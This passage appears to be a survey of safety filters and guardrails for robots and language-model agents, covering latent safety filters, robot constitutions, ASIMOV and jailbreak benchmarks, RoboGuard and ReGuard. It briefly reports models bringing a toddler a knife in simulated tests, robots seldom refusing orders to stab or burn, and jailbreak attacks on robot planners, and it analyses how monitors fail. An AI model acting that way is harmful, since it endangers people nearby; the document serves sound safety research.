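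They also tested the filter on two policies trained by imitation. The bad policy learned from demonstrations of lifting the bag by its closed end, recorded with the opening sealed from the inside so nothing could fall out. It spilled in 11 of 15 lifts without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it, and three of those four spills lost a single Skittle. The good policy, trained on careful lifts, spilled a single Skittle once with the filter and once without it, so the filter does not seem to interfere with competent behaviour. With 15 lifts per condition, the improvement for the bad policy is probably real, but its true spill rate with the filter could be anywhere from about 8 to 55 percent.

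The filter also worked with Skittles bags of other colours and on a black tablecloth. It failed with classic and peanut M&M's, whose bags are stiffer. With the classic M&M's, it started to override the movement before the spill but could not prevent the spill. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the encoder handled the new bags well enough but the world model mispredicted how they would move.

### When the predictions are wrong

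A latent filter can protect only against outcomes that its world model can predict, so the training data has to include failures. In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) trained a world model on drives that never entered one dangerous region. When they used it to predict a drive into that region, the predicted images showed the car jumping to a safe place. A value function learned from such predictions will rate the drive as safe.

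UNISafe trains several networks to predict the next latent state and measures how much their predictions disagree. If the disagreement exceeds a threshold, it counts the situation as a failure, just like a spill. The fallback therefore learns to avoid unfamiliar situations before the robot enters them, whereas an ordinary alarm would sound only once the robot was in one.

In a simulated task, an arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three. Across 1,000 starting positions, the arm failed 41 percent of the time with no filter, 30 percent with the original latent filter and 20 percent with UNISafe. The share of unfinished attempts rose from 1 to 8 percent, and UNISafe overrode 38 percent of actions, compared with 7 percent for the original filter. UNISafe also prevented more collapses than the original filter when a real arm replayed 50 failed Jenga moves.

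Disagreement is a useful warning only if the networks make different mistakes. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) added a slippery patch where the simulated car moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. The networks all kept predicting the old speed, so their disagreement stayed low up to the collision.

Cao and Bansal's own filter compares each prediction with what the cameras show a moment later. It then uses the lowest V among all latent states within some radius of the next prediction. The radius grows when recent predictions have been poor. It starts at its maximum, so the filter is most cautious before any predictions have been checked.

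Cao and Bansal tested their filter on a real arm that used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin, in 480 runs that replayed recorded movements. When the camera images arrived late, their filter rescued twice as many failing throws as the best of three rivals, which included UNISafe. In a simulated task with a vase, UNISafe had the fewest failures after similar disruptions, but it often left the arm stalled. Cao and Bansal say that their method is reactive and gives no formal safety guarantee. It can respond only after detecting a prediction error, which is a problem when the first large error is the spill itself.

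### Hazards missing from the latent state

Some hazards do not show up in an ordinary image. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) tested this with a robot arm holding a pan of wax on a hotplate, and defined failure as wax above 72°C. A filter with both an ordinary and a thermal camera lifted the pan in time in all 20 trials, while one with only the ordinary camera failed to lift it in 17 of 20. The main problem was the second filter's learned fallback, which left the pan where it was even though the monitor tended to intervene early.

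Kim and colleagues got a better fallback for a robot with only an ordinary camera by training a third world model to predict thermal images from ordinary ones. The filter using this model lifted the pan in all 20 trials, probably because the model had learned to associate lifting with cooling. It still couldn't measure the temperature, so it lifted the pan earlier and at less consistent temperatures than the filter with a thermal camera.

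Better conventional cameras don't reliably show a robot whether an object is hot. *Safe-Night VLA* (2026) reports that a robot policy using colour and depth cameras was poor at telling hot bottles from cold ones, even in good light. Thermal input helped, but the policy still had trouble locating a cold bottle in the dark when the bottle was close to room temperature.

In a second experiment, Kim and colleagues had a robot arm tilt an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. A camera shows a spill clearly, but only once it has happened. The camera-only model assigned a spill probability below 20 percent to more than half of the movements that caused spills. A model that also used a touch sensor in the gripper made this mistake once in 50 trials.

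Kim and colleagues then adjusted each filter's threshold to let through about 12 percent of spills. The camera-only filter had to intervene at a predicted probability of 2 percent, compared with 24 percent for the filter with touch. Both let 14 percent of full bottles spill. Better sensing again reduced false interventions. With empty bottles, the camera-only filter stopped 82 percent of harmless pours, while the filter with touch stopped 40 percent.

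Even when a sensor detects the hazard, the encoder may discard that information. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, simulated a ball in a maze with a randomly placed block that was visible to the camera. They built 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in where the block was, so that the same push was safe in one scene and caused a collision in the other. In each pair, an ordinary world model's encoder gave the two scenes nearly identical latent states, and the filter built on that model made the same decision for both.

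No classifier can recover information that the encoder has dropped. To measure this loss, Mootz and colleagues grouped similar latent states and actions into cells and counted how many safe actions shared a cell with a dangerous one. A filter that makes one decision per cell must refuse all of those safe actions to avoid accepting any recorded dangerous action. With the ordinary encoder, about 96 percent of safe actions shared a cell with a dangerous one.

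Adding safety labels to the world model's training barely helped. A separate small encoder, trained only on the safety labels, cut the share to about 45 percent. Mootz and colleagues then built a practical filter on each encoder and set all three to accept about 2 percent of dangerous actions. The filter with the separate encoder refused 16 percent of safe actions, about half as many as each of the others. With that filter, the ball reached 72 percent of reachable goals, as many as with no filter, compared with 39 and 32 percent for the other two. These results come from one maze, but they suggest that a safety filter should not simply reuse the internal state of the model that plans the robot's actions.

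### One filter that receives its rule as text

All these filters have a fixed failure set, so a new rule requires new training. That would be impractical in homes, where one family might want the robot to keep away from a vase and another from a sleeping cat. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) describes a single trained filter that receives its rule as a sentence, such as "avoid the wine bottle". The part of π0.5 that processes images and text combines the camera views, the sentence and the arm's position into one latent state. The value function and fallback then work as before.

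All the experiments were simulated, and the rules were simpler than a ban on spilling. In two tasks, moving a block and wiping a table, the arm had to avoid one or two named objects. In a third, it had to pick up coloured blocks in a given order. Tabbara and colleagues compared the general filter with specialised filters, each trained for one object or colour. The table shows the camera-based results over 50 scenes per task.

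| Task and measure | No filter | Specialised filters | General filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a block: collisions | 76% | 56% | 46% |
| Moving a block: success | 100% | 54% | 40% |
| Wiping: collisions | 84% | 58% | 72% |
| Wiping: dirt removed | 62% | 6% | 6% |
| Three blocks: correct order | 0% | 74% | 80% |
| Three blocks: stack finished | 0% | 34% | 52% |
| Four blocks: correct order | 0% | 50% | 64% |
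| Four blocks: stack finished | 0% | 2% | 0% |

The general filter did better at ordering blocks, perhaps because rules that differ only in a colour have a lot in common. The collision results are poor for both kinds of filter, and wiping almost stopped. Perception explains only part of this, because when the filters received the exact position of every object, the specialised ones cut collisions during wiping to 18 percent, but the general one still had 48 percent.

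Tabbara and colleagues also checked whether their filter followed the wording of the rule, since a filter that kept the arm away from everything would satisfy any rule about avoiding objects. They put two objects in each scene, named one in the rule, and steered the arm towards each in turn. Ideally, the arm would never hit the named object and would always reach the other one. They then repeated the test with objects that weren't used in the filter's training.

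| Task | Objects | Hit the named object | Reached the other object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a block | Familiar | 26% | 74% |
| Moving a block | New | 52% | 60% |
| Wiping | Familiar | 38% | 56% |
| Wiping | New | 56% | 70% |

The text clearly influenced the filter when the objects were familiar, but with new objects in the block-moving task, the arm hit the forbidden object almost as often as it reached the permitted one. The filter handled new colours better than new objects. With two unfamiliar colours, the arm picked up three blocks in the correct order 82 percent of the time, about the same as with familiar colours, but with four blocks the figure fell from 64 to 44 percent.

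To accept any rule a user types about spills, the system would also need a way to label violations of that rule. In these experiments, the labels came from exact distances in the simulator. Tabbara and colleagues tested whether vision-language models could supply labels instead, using 500 images, half of which showed a robot disturbing an object it should have avoided. The best of eleven models, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, recognized 56.4 percent of the failures and 95.2 percent of the safe images. Several others labelled almost everything safe. Newer models may do better, but a classifier trained on labels that miss over two-fifths of failures is likely to learn a failure set that omits many of them.

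Speed is a smaller obstacle. The filter takes about 220 milliseconds to search for a safe action close to the proposed one, but the robot needs a command every 50 milliseconds. Using the fallback's action directly takes 43 milliseconds but somewhat reduces task success.

### Whether a learned fallback is verified

A learned fallback does not meet Simplex's requirement for verification. Nobody has proved it safe in advance, and checking each plan during operation, as Black-Box Simplex does, would rely on a model that is also learned. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that their filter has no formal assurance, because errors in the world model, the classifier and the value function can combine.

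Adding a safety margin is the usual way to allow for such errors, but with a learned fallback, a larger margin can lead to more failures. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2025), an earlier paper from the group behind the language-conditioned filter, describes five filters trained for a simulated overtaking manoeuvre. The filters differed only in their random starting values. The car crashed or left the road in 46 percent of runs without a filter and in 2 to 22 percent with one, depending on the filter. The worst filter had the largest margin, so it often took over far from danger, where its fallback had little training. Statistical tests therefore have to cover the fallback as well as the monitor.

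One way to test a monitor is conformal calibration, which sets its threshold using dangerous cases kept out of training. Mootz and colleagues had their monitor score 598 dangerous actions and set the threshold at the 11th-lowest danger score. If a new dangerous action comes from the same source as those 598, it has at most an 11 in 599 chance, or 1.8 percent, of scoring below the threshold and getting through. This limit holds however inaccurate the monitor is, because a worse monitor blocks more safe actions instead of letting more dangerous ones through.

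The result is an average, though, and can hide a high error rate for one kind of danger. The filter with the ordinary encoder met its 2 percent target overall but accepted 15 percent of the dangers caused by the block. Small risks per action also add up. About 17 percent of the recorded actions in the maze were dangerous. If a filter accepts 2 percent of dangerous actions independently, a run of 60 actions from the same mix has about an 18 percent chance of including at least one accepted danger. The 598 actions were also random, whereas a working robot's actions come from a planner, so the assumption that both come from the same source may fail.

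The calibration also covers only the monitor. Mootz and colleagues can extend their bound to the whole filter because their fallback is to brake, and they assume that braking from a safe state keeps the ball safe. They checked 2,500 simulated stops and found no later contact. Pairing a learned monitor with a simple fallback like this makes the evidence much stronger, but it is less clear what the equivalent fallback would be for a half-lifted bag.

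*Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) continues the calibration during operation. It adjusts the threshold as the robot moves and limits the average rate of actions that the learned value function rates as unsafe. The value function may be wrong, so the rate of actions that are actually unsafe could exceed this limit. On the slippery patch, Cao and Bansal found that the method's error signal stayed at zero for several steps, and the car crashed.

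The most direct evidence comes from testing the finished system as a whole. Tabbara and colleagues (2025) keep the monitor, fallback and task controller unchanged, run them together N times from typical starting states and count the failures, k. The probability that a new run is safe then follows a Beta(N − k, k + 1) distribution. The best of their five filters had one failure in 50 runs. That result gives 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 9 percent, although strictly a filter picked for its good score needs fresh runs. Showing with the same confidence that failures occur less than once in 1,000 runs takes about 3,000 runs without a failure.

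At one lift a minute, 3,000 lifts of a bag take 50 hours, which is practical for a factory robot that packs the same product every day. But the result applies only to the mix of bags, grips and task policies in the test, and switching from Skittles to M&M's was enough to make Nakamura and colleagues' filter fail. A household robot will keep encountering objects that weren't in the test, so a good test result is much weaker evidence that its next lift will be safe.

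## Written safety rules for household robots

People can often state a household hazard in one sentence, even when no training images of it exist. Most adults know not to put a soft toy on a hot stove, hand someone a knife blade-first, or carry a full cup over a laptop. Language models have learned much of this common sense from text, so several research groups use written rules and a language model's judgement to decide what a robot may do.

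Each of these hazards depends on what the robot is holding, what that object contains, what is nearby and who will receive the object, not on position alone. A saucepan belongs above the stove, and the gripper may pass over the laptop if it holds a dry sponge. A blade may point at a chopping board but not at the person taking the knife. Nobody could list all the combinations by hand. A home with 200 kinds of object has 39,800 ordered pairs of the form "X above Y", and each pair may need a different answer when a cup is full or the stove is on.

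Even a complete list of pairs would miss some hazards. In *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety*, Tsai, Lyu and colleagues (2026) describe a robot moving a desk lamp whose cord has caught round the handle of a glass pitcher. The arm can stay well clear of the pitcher and still drag it off the table. Their other example is a folded cloth that looks clean although the robot has just used it to wipe up paint.

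### Constitutions and the ASIMOV benchmark

Google DeepMind, Alphabet's AI laboratory, has worked on robot constitutions, which are lists of rules in ordinary language. A model receives the rules with a description or image of the situation and judges whether an action is acceptable. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) generated such rules automatically and tested them on the ASIMOV benchmark, which they built partly from hospital injury reports.

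Short rules tend to be too blunt. "Never pick up a knife" would stop a robot from emptying the dishwasher. Sermanet and colleagues therefore used software to add nuance to the rules. With the best generated constitution, the model agreed with human judgement in 84.3 percent of cases, a higher rate than with human-written rules. But a constitution supplies only the monitor. If the model rejects an action halfway through a task, the robot still needs a safe way to deal with whatever it is holding.

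Later versions of the benchmark are closer to real robot work. ASIMOV-2.0, which Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues present in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, includes questions about the limits of a particular robot body, such as whether a box is too heavy for it to lift. According to *ARC* (2026), every major model tested broke at least 30 percent of the constraints when it had to combine those limits with physics and images. The models included GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which are now more than a year old.

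The ASIMOV-Agentic benchmark, released in July 2026, tests a model that supervises another model. In Google DeepMind's current system, a reasoning model called Gemini Robotics ER 2 plans the task and calls a vision-language-action policy to carry out the movements. The benchmark measures whether the supervising model refuses unsafe calls and asks for human help when it is uncertain (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*). Hansen and Xu (2026) report in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* that ER 2 stops a humanoid when someone is nearby and resumes work once the area is clear.

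The newest version, ASIMOV-Jailbreak, came out on 10 November 2026 and tests whether a robot resists unsafe requests disguised as routine tasks. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026) reports 99.5 percent jailbreak resistance for the general model Gemini 4 Argon and 82 percent for ER 2, but notes that Google DeepMind did not say the 99.5 percent was a score on the new benchmark. Resisting trickery is only part of household safety, since a robot can misjudge hot water when nobody is trying to deceive it.

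### RoboGuard: constraints on a plan

With a constitution, a language model makes the final judgement. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran et al., 2025) describes RoboGuard, a system that uses a language model only to translate the rules and enforces them with formal logic.

1. An operator writes general rules in ordinary language.
2. A trusted language model, separate from the one that plans the robot's work, receives the rules and a map of the scene. The map lists places, objects and how they connect. The model doesn't receive the user's request, so a malicious request can't talk it out of a rule.
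3. It writes constraints in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events.
4. A program compares the proposed plan with the constraints. If they conflict, it searches for a plan that satisfies every constraint and departs as little as possible from what the user wanted.

Suppose the rule is "don't bring sharp objects to children" and the map shows a knife in the kitchen and a child in the playroom. The constraint could be

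G (holding_knife → ¬ in_playroom),

where G means "at every step", the arrow means "implies" and ¬ means "not". If the plan is to fetch the knife and take it to the playroom, the program cuts the last step. Temporal logic can also express order, for example that the robot must not help anybody into a bath until it has measured the water.

In tests with jailbreaking attacks, RoboGuard reduced the share of unsafe plans that the robot carried out from 92 percent to below 2.5 percent, without impairing safe plans. The tests included a real mobile robot. This is strong evidence that RoboGuard works against a hostile user when the map is reasonably accurate, but it doesn't show how well RoboGuard would work in a cluttered kitchen.

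The logic step is exact, so the main risks are in the map and the translation. If the map omits the child, no constraint will cover the playroom. Results from CORE, a related system for a four-legged robot, are consistent with this. CORE infers rules from camera images and turns them into boundaries on the ground. Tsai and colleagues report that its remaining failures in 30 trials came from misreading the situation or misplacing the boundary, not from failing to enforce a correct boundary.

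RoboGuard also works with whole actions. A plan can include "hand over the knife" as a single step without specifying which way the blade points. A check on the blade's direction has to examine the robot's movements.

### Semantic safety filters: limits on movement

*Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation* (Brunke et al., 2024) describes a safety filter that uses cameras to build a three-dimensional map with a label on each object. A language model takes these labels and the name of the object the robot is holding, and identifies unsafe combinations. The resulting restrictions can include keeping a cup of water from being held above a laptop, moving cautiously near certain objects, or not tilting the held object.

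The filter turns each answer into a control barrier function like those in the collision filters. For the cup and the laptop, the forbidden region is the column of air above the laptop, and h is the distance from the cup to that column. For tilting, h can be the largest permitted angle minus the current angle. To add caution, the filter can use a smaller α, which makes the arm slow earlier. Lowering α from 10 to 2 would make the gripper in the earlier example start to slow 10 centimetres from the obstacle instead of 2 centimetres.

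An engineer can inspect this filter's unsafe region and see that it covers the laptop, because the filter doesn't learn the region from examples as the language-conditioned filters do. But the engineer has to choose the types of limit in advance, and none of them fits the lamp cord, because the danger doesn't come from the arm's position or angle.

Tsai and colleagues report that in physical trials the filter constrained the arm differently depending on whether it carried a dry sponge or a cup of water. Accounting for the held object reduces unnecessary interventions, because the arm can carry a dry sponge by the short path over a laptop. In a kitchen, the filter blocked attempts to put a metal cup in a microwave and a spray can on a stove.

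### Running a bath for a frail person

*What "Safe Robot" Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) describes an imagined care-home resident in 2036 who tells a humanoid to run a bath, "nice and toasty". The request is ordinary, but a robot that carries it out needs several rules, each with a fallback and a limit that a sensor can check.

| Rule | Measurable limit | Fallback | What needs judgement |
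|---|---|---|---|
| Don't scald the resident | Water at 44°C or below | Close the hot tap, add cold water | Whether 44°C is too hot for this person |
| Don't let them slip under | Water below a marked level | Close both taps, let some water out | How well they can sit up unaided |
| Don't let them fall | Their weight stays over their feet or a seat | Bring them to the nearest seat | Which seat is nearest, and how firmly to hold |
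| Don't leave them alone in the water | Someone able to help is within reach | Stay, call staff, drain the bath | Whether another emergency justifies leaving |

The first row is closest to the aircraft case. British care-home guidance sets a maximum water temperature of 44°C for people at risk of scalding. Suppose a bath holds 100 litres at 40°C and the hot tap adds 12 litres a minute at 60°C. If the water mixes evenly, it reaches 44°C after about two minutes and is then warming by about 1.5°C a minute. If the robot takes ten seconds to close the tap, the water warms by another quarter of a degree, so the monitor must act at about 43.7°C. If the thermometer may also be wrong by 1°C, the monitor must act at 42.7°C.

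Someone still has to decide that 44°C is the right maximum for the bath. If the resident has poor feeling in their feet or faints easily in hot water, a nurse should set that limit. But it is the resident's bath, and they have asked for it hot. Tsai and colleagues propose giving a robot its safety requirements and its task as separate inputs, with a record of who may change each requirement. A request for a "toasty" bath could then raise the target from 38 to 41°C but not change the maximum. This settles who has authority in the software, though people may reasonably disagree about how much of that authority a competent adult should hand over.

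The water level is easier to measure with a float switch than with a camera. According to Hansen and Xu, ER 2 correctly identifies which of five stages of a task a video frame shows 57.4 percent of the time. It is better at finding the moment of a key event, such as when to stop pouring coffee, with 91.3 percent accuracy and an average error of 0.96 seconds. A one-second delay adds only 0.2 litres to the bath, but missing the moment altogether could flood the room.

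The bath can keep getting hotter after the robot stops. If the robot froze with its hand on the hot tap when the water reached 44°C, the bath would pass 47°C within three minutes. The fallback for the first row is therefore an action rather than a stop, and the robot must remain able to perform it.

If a robot freezes while helping a resident step over the rim of the bath, it leaves them standing on one leg. As with lifting and dressing, the robot has to finish part of the movement, and which part depends on where the resident's weight is. If the robot gets a low-battery warning while the resident is in the water, going to its charger would leave them alone. Draining the bath removes the risk of drowning but leaves the resident wet and cold, so a person still has to come.

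In an experiment that Tsai and colleagues cite, a robot arm carrying a cup of water stopped in 0.73 seconds when its controller did not account for the liquid, but the water tilted by 22.3 degrees and spilled. When the controller accounted for the liquid, the arm took 0.87 seconds to stop and the water tilted by only 5.3 degrees. The gentler stop needs an earlier warning, so a monitor that doesn't take the full cup into account may trigger too late.

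A broad rule doesn't avoid these choices. Isaac Asimov's fictional First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, let one come to harm. Gripping a slipping resident hard may bruise them, while holding back may let them drown, and the law gives no way to weigh these harms. *On the Dual-Use Dilemma in Physical Reasoning and Force* (2025) added the First Law to the prompts of models controlling a robot. This reduced harmful contact but also inhibited helpful tasks that require force. In a care home, inhibiting such tasks is a false intervention, and in some cases it leaves a person without help they need.

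### Separate guardrails or a safer model

Semantic filters and RoboGuard sit outside the model that plans the robot's work, while a constitution can also shape that model's training. Researchers disagree about whether an outside check is necessary.

In *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that these robots need a guardrail separate from the model that controls them. Catastrophic failures rarely appear in training data, so the model gets little practice at avoiding them, and without a guardrail nothing stops the robot from acting on the model's errors in unfamiliar situations. They propose two gates that the model cannot bypass. A decision gate rejects plans that make no sense in context, and an action gate adjusts movements that would exceed a physical limit. The guardrail should share neither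 parameters nor training objectives with the model it checks, because otherwise both may make the same mistake.

Kim and colleagues also set out the opposing view, that safety belongs inside the model. Its supporters point out that training has already made language models much better at following people's intentions and avoiding harmful output. A practical argument is that a model that can predict spills can have the robot put a lid on the cup before it sets off, while a filter can only react to the route. The collision experiments also showed that filters push learned policies into positions they never trained on. A policy that chose safe movements itself would not have this problem.

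Recent tests are evidence against relying on the model alone. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) tested five current Claude models in six everyday scenarios. In written versions, the models were nearly always helpful, honest and harmless. When they controlled a simulated robot in the same situations, they did much worse, and Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The scenarios were meant to provoke failures, so this isn't an estimate of how often it would happen in a home. The results do show that a high score on written questions, including many of those in the original ASIMOV benchmark, is weak evidence of how a model will act when it controls a robot.

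Models also refuse hazardous orders unevenly. In the RoboHarm benchmark, three models controlled real robot arms and received orders for five hazardous tasks. *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) reports 22 explicit refusals in 300 trials, 20 of them by one model on one task. *Inspect Robots* (2026) later tested six models on four of the RoboHarm instructions. Four of the six models refused in most trials to mutilate a human-shaped object.

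But the example of the toddler and the knife doesn't clearly support a separate guardrail either. Bhamidipaty and colleagues attribute such failures largely to the models' poor understanding of their surroundings. A second model with the same camera images might also fail to notice the toddler, or mistake the knife for a spoon. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that foundation models from different companies often share training data and design choices, so a guardrail built on one may fail in the same situations as the model it checks.

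Rachman and colleagues give the example of a robot that makes 10,000 movements a day and acts as intended 99 percent of the time, which means it makes 100 mistakes a day. Most would be trivial, such as dropping a sock. If a monitor catches 99 percent of mistakes and its errors are unrelated to the robot's, one mistake a day gets through. But if 20 of the 100 mistakes come from a misreading of the scene that the monitor shares, about 21 get through, and improving the monitor in other ways can't bring the number below 20.

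The monitor can also make mistakes. If it wrongly blocks 1 percent of the 9,900 good movements each day, it causes 99 false interventions, about as many as the mistakes it was installed to catch. Near a hot pan or a person stepping into a bath, some of those interventions will themselves do harm. A better model helps with both problems because it makes fewer mistakes and leaves the monitor less to do.

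Kim and colleagues discuss a robot that is carrying a hot pan when a child walks towards its path. A decision gate with a fixed rule about hot objects and children rejects the plan, and the robot freezes holding the pan. In their design, the monitor instead enlarges the zone the robot must keep clear around the child, say from 0.3 metres to 1 metre, and the robot slows down and puts the pan somewhere farther away. The decision gate stops the plan only if the action gate can't maintain that distance. This is better than freezing, but it is a proposal, not an experiment. In a kitchen with 1.2 metres between the counters, often no route will keep the robot a metre from the child, so it needs another fallback, perhaps setting the pan down at the back of the nearest counter.

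Only some checks are therefore necessary. A thermostatic valve on the bath tap keeps working even if the robot misjudges the water temperature, and a force sensor in the wrist works without interpreting the scene. Because such checks measure the hazard independently, there is little reason to leave them out, however good the model becomes. A separate module adds less for hazards that can be detected only by understanding the scene, such as the caught lamp cord. For those, most of the safety has to come from better perception in the model or from additional sensors.

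Google DeepMind combines both approaches. Its *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* compares the company's semantic, physical and operational safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes that the others should cover. The safeguards can do this only if they have different weaknesses. ER 2 supervises an action model from the same Gemini family, the kind of overlap Kim and colleagues warn about. On the same page, the company cautions that an earlier model's ability to stop work when people come close "is not a guaranteed safety-rated system". A care home would need a separate, certified person detector before it could rely on the robot to stop.

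## A guardrail that steers a language-model agent back to safety

If a monitor stops a robot that is running a bath, the hot tap stays open. Most guardrails for language-model agents can't handle this problem, because they only classify an agent's output as safe or unsafe, usually with a model trained on labelled text, and block whatever looks unsafe. A chatbot that refuses a request leaves the world as it was, but an agent in the middle of a task may be in a situation that gets worse if it does nothing.

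In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) argue that refusing to act can be unsafe. If an agent is steering a car towards an obstacle at high speed, blocking its next command causes a crash. Their system, ReGuard, is the most direct transfer of robotic safety filters to language-model agents. It checks each action the agent proposes and replaces dangerous ones with its own.

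ReGuard also defines failure by outcomes rather than words, because whether the text "steer left" is safe depends on where the car is. The failure set contains states of the world, such as the car touching an obstacle or a user's bank balance falling below their monthly living costs. An action is dangerous if it leads to one of these states.

### One small model as monitor and fallback

ReGuard is a retrained version of the one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, a tiny language model by current standards. It reads a text description of the situation. A language model scores every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the score normally reflects how likely that token is. Pandya and colleagues retrain the model so that the score instead reflects how far the system can stay from failure after that choice. In the driving test, the choices are the letters A, B and C, for steering right,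 going straight or steering left.

Leaving out a discount factor that makes training converge, the score of action a in situation z is

Q(z, a) = min{ ℓ(s′), max over a′ of Q(z′, a′) },

where s′ is the state after the action, ℓ(s′) is its distance from the failure set, and z′ is the model's representation of the new situation. This is the value function from the rover example, worked out for one particular first action. If the agent's proposed action has a positive score, it goes ahead. Otherwise ReGuard carries out the action with the highest score. The same numbers serve as monitor and fallback, so training changes both together.

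The model learns them by trial and error in a simulator, where it can crash repeatedly without causing damage. In the driving test, it also learned to reach the end of the course, so a positive score means the car can get there without hitting anything. Training took 66 hours on one graphics card. ReGuard works without access to the agent's weights or training data, so one guardrail can protect several different agents.

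### The driving test

The simulated car moves at a constant 10 m/s, has no brakes and has a turning radius of 12 metres. Every half second, the model chooses how to steer. The course is 90 metres long and 60 metres wide, with two fixed round obstacles. Pandya and colleagues chose this task because they could compute a nearly ideal filter for it and compare ReGuard with that filter, not to propose that language models should drive cars.

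In the first experiment, each model steered for the whole run.

| Model | Reached the goal | Crashed or left the road |
|---|---|---|
| Filter given the true state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| Llama 1B trained to copy that filter | 81.9% | 16.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Llama 1B trained on another model's judgements | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |
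| GPT-4o mini | 23.4% | 70.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 22.8% | 76.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 22.3% | 72.5% |

ReGuard came within eight percentage points of the filter that had the true state. That filter still failed in 13.2 percent of runs, probably because failure is unavoidable from some starting positions. ReGuard received exact distances to the obstacles and road edges as text, so the experiment didn't test perception, which caused most of the robots' problems.

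The gap between ReGuard and the general models is less impressive than it looks, because ReGuard had practised on these same two obstacles for 66 hours and the others had no training for the task. The general models also date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones might do much better. A fairer comparison is with the Llama model whose reward came from a language model's judgements of whether each action would keep the car safe. It started from the same one-billion-parameter model as ReGuard, but the judgements were poor and it drove badly. The training methods and times also differed, but this comparison is the paper's best evidence for learning from outcomes.

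### Why the guardrail that only blocked had the fewest failures

In the next experiment, three Llama models of different sizes drove the car, and a guardrail took over only when its monitor flagged a problem. The same ReGuard guardrail protected all three models. The main comparison was a guardrail modelled on Llama Guard, which labels text as safe or unsafe. Pandya and colleagues trained this second guardrail on 200,000 examples, labelled by whether the next state was a failure, and its only response to danger was to stop.

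ReGuard had the highest success rate with every driver, but the rival had the lowest failure rate. It did this by ending the simulation before the car crashed. Its success rate was no higher than that of the unprotected models because it never steered the car around an obstacle.

Suppose an agent finishes 30 of 100 runs and crashes in the other 70. If a guardrail halts each of those 70 runs one step before impact, the test will record 30 successes and no failures. But a real car can't be halted this way, so all 70 would still crash. A guardrail test therefore has to continue each run after the intervention, or at least count halted runs separately.

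### Why a next-step monitor intervenes too late

Pandya and colleagues also gave the rival monitor a fallback that could steer. For this they used the model trained to copy the true-state filter. That model had reached the goal in 81.9 percent of runs when driving alone, but combining it with the monitor did not substantially raise the success rate.

The geometry of the course explains this. Suppose the car is heading for the centre of an obstacle of radius 10 metres, and its sharpest turn follows a circle of radius 12 metres. The car misses the obstacle if the two circles don't overlap, so their centres must be at least 22 metres apart. The centre of the turning circle is 12 metres directly to the side of the car, so the car must start turning at least √(22² − 12²), or about 18.4 metres, from the obstacle's centre, which is about 8.4 metres from its edge.

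The car covers 5 metres per step. When it is 9 metres from the edge, driving straight on leaves it undamaged at 4 metres, so a monitor that checks only the next step allows the move. At 4 metres the monitor rejects driving straight on, but by then no turn can miss the obstacle. Even a good fallback is useless, just as braking was for the rover 3 metres from the wall. ReGuard trains its monitor to check beyond the next step, so it can reject the move at 9 metres, while a turn still works.

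This result shows that the monitor has to look far enough ahead for the fallback to work, but not that the two have to be trained together, as they are in ReGuard. Nobody tested a forward-looking monitor with a separately trained fallback, but classical Simplex makes that combination work by designing the monitor around an existing fallback.

### A monitor that overrates its own fallback

ReGuard's monitor often approves actions that its fallback cannot recover from. Pandya and colleagues compared the monitor's decision on each proposed action with what happened if the action went ahead and the fallback then took over. The monitor approved 99 percent of the actions after which the fallback kept the car safe, but rejected only 56 percent of those after which the fallback failed.

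So the monitor let through 44 of every 100 actions that its own fallback could not recover from. Later checks can't reliably fix this, because the fallback by definition fails if it takes over after one of these actions, and the car stays safe only if the agent happens to drive better than the fallback.

The monitor's verdicts closely matched those of the true-state filter, with an F1 score of 0.99 out of 1. This is consistent with the 56 percent figure because the F1 score concerns whether a nearly ideal driver could still avoid a crash, while the 56 percent concerns whether ReGuard's fallback could. In the terms used for Simplex, the monitor learned something close to the safe set, but it needed to learn the smaller region that its own fallback can handle.

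The formula for Q can lead to this error because it assumes that the best available action will follow at every later step, while the fallback picks its actions using learned scores that contain mistakes. The highest of several uncertain scores also tends to be an overestimate. Pandya and colleagues used double Q-learning, which reduces this bias but does not remove it. Training the monitor and fallback in one network doesn't guarantee that the monitor accurately estimates how well the fallback will work.

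One remedy would be to freeze the fallback, run it in the simulator from many borderline states, and retrain the monitor on the results. A simpler one is to approve an action only when its score is well above zero, though a larger margin can backfire, as it did in the simulated overtaking manoeuvre.

A guardrail needs to catch dangerous actions without rejecting those it can recover from. When GPT-5 acted as the monitor, it rejected 92 percent of the actions its own steering could not recover from, but approved only 2 percent of the actions it could recover from. A guardrail with this monitor would take over almost all the time.

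### Keeping a shopping cart under $50

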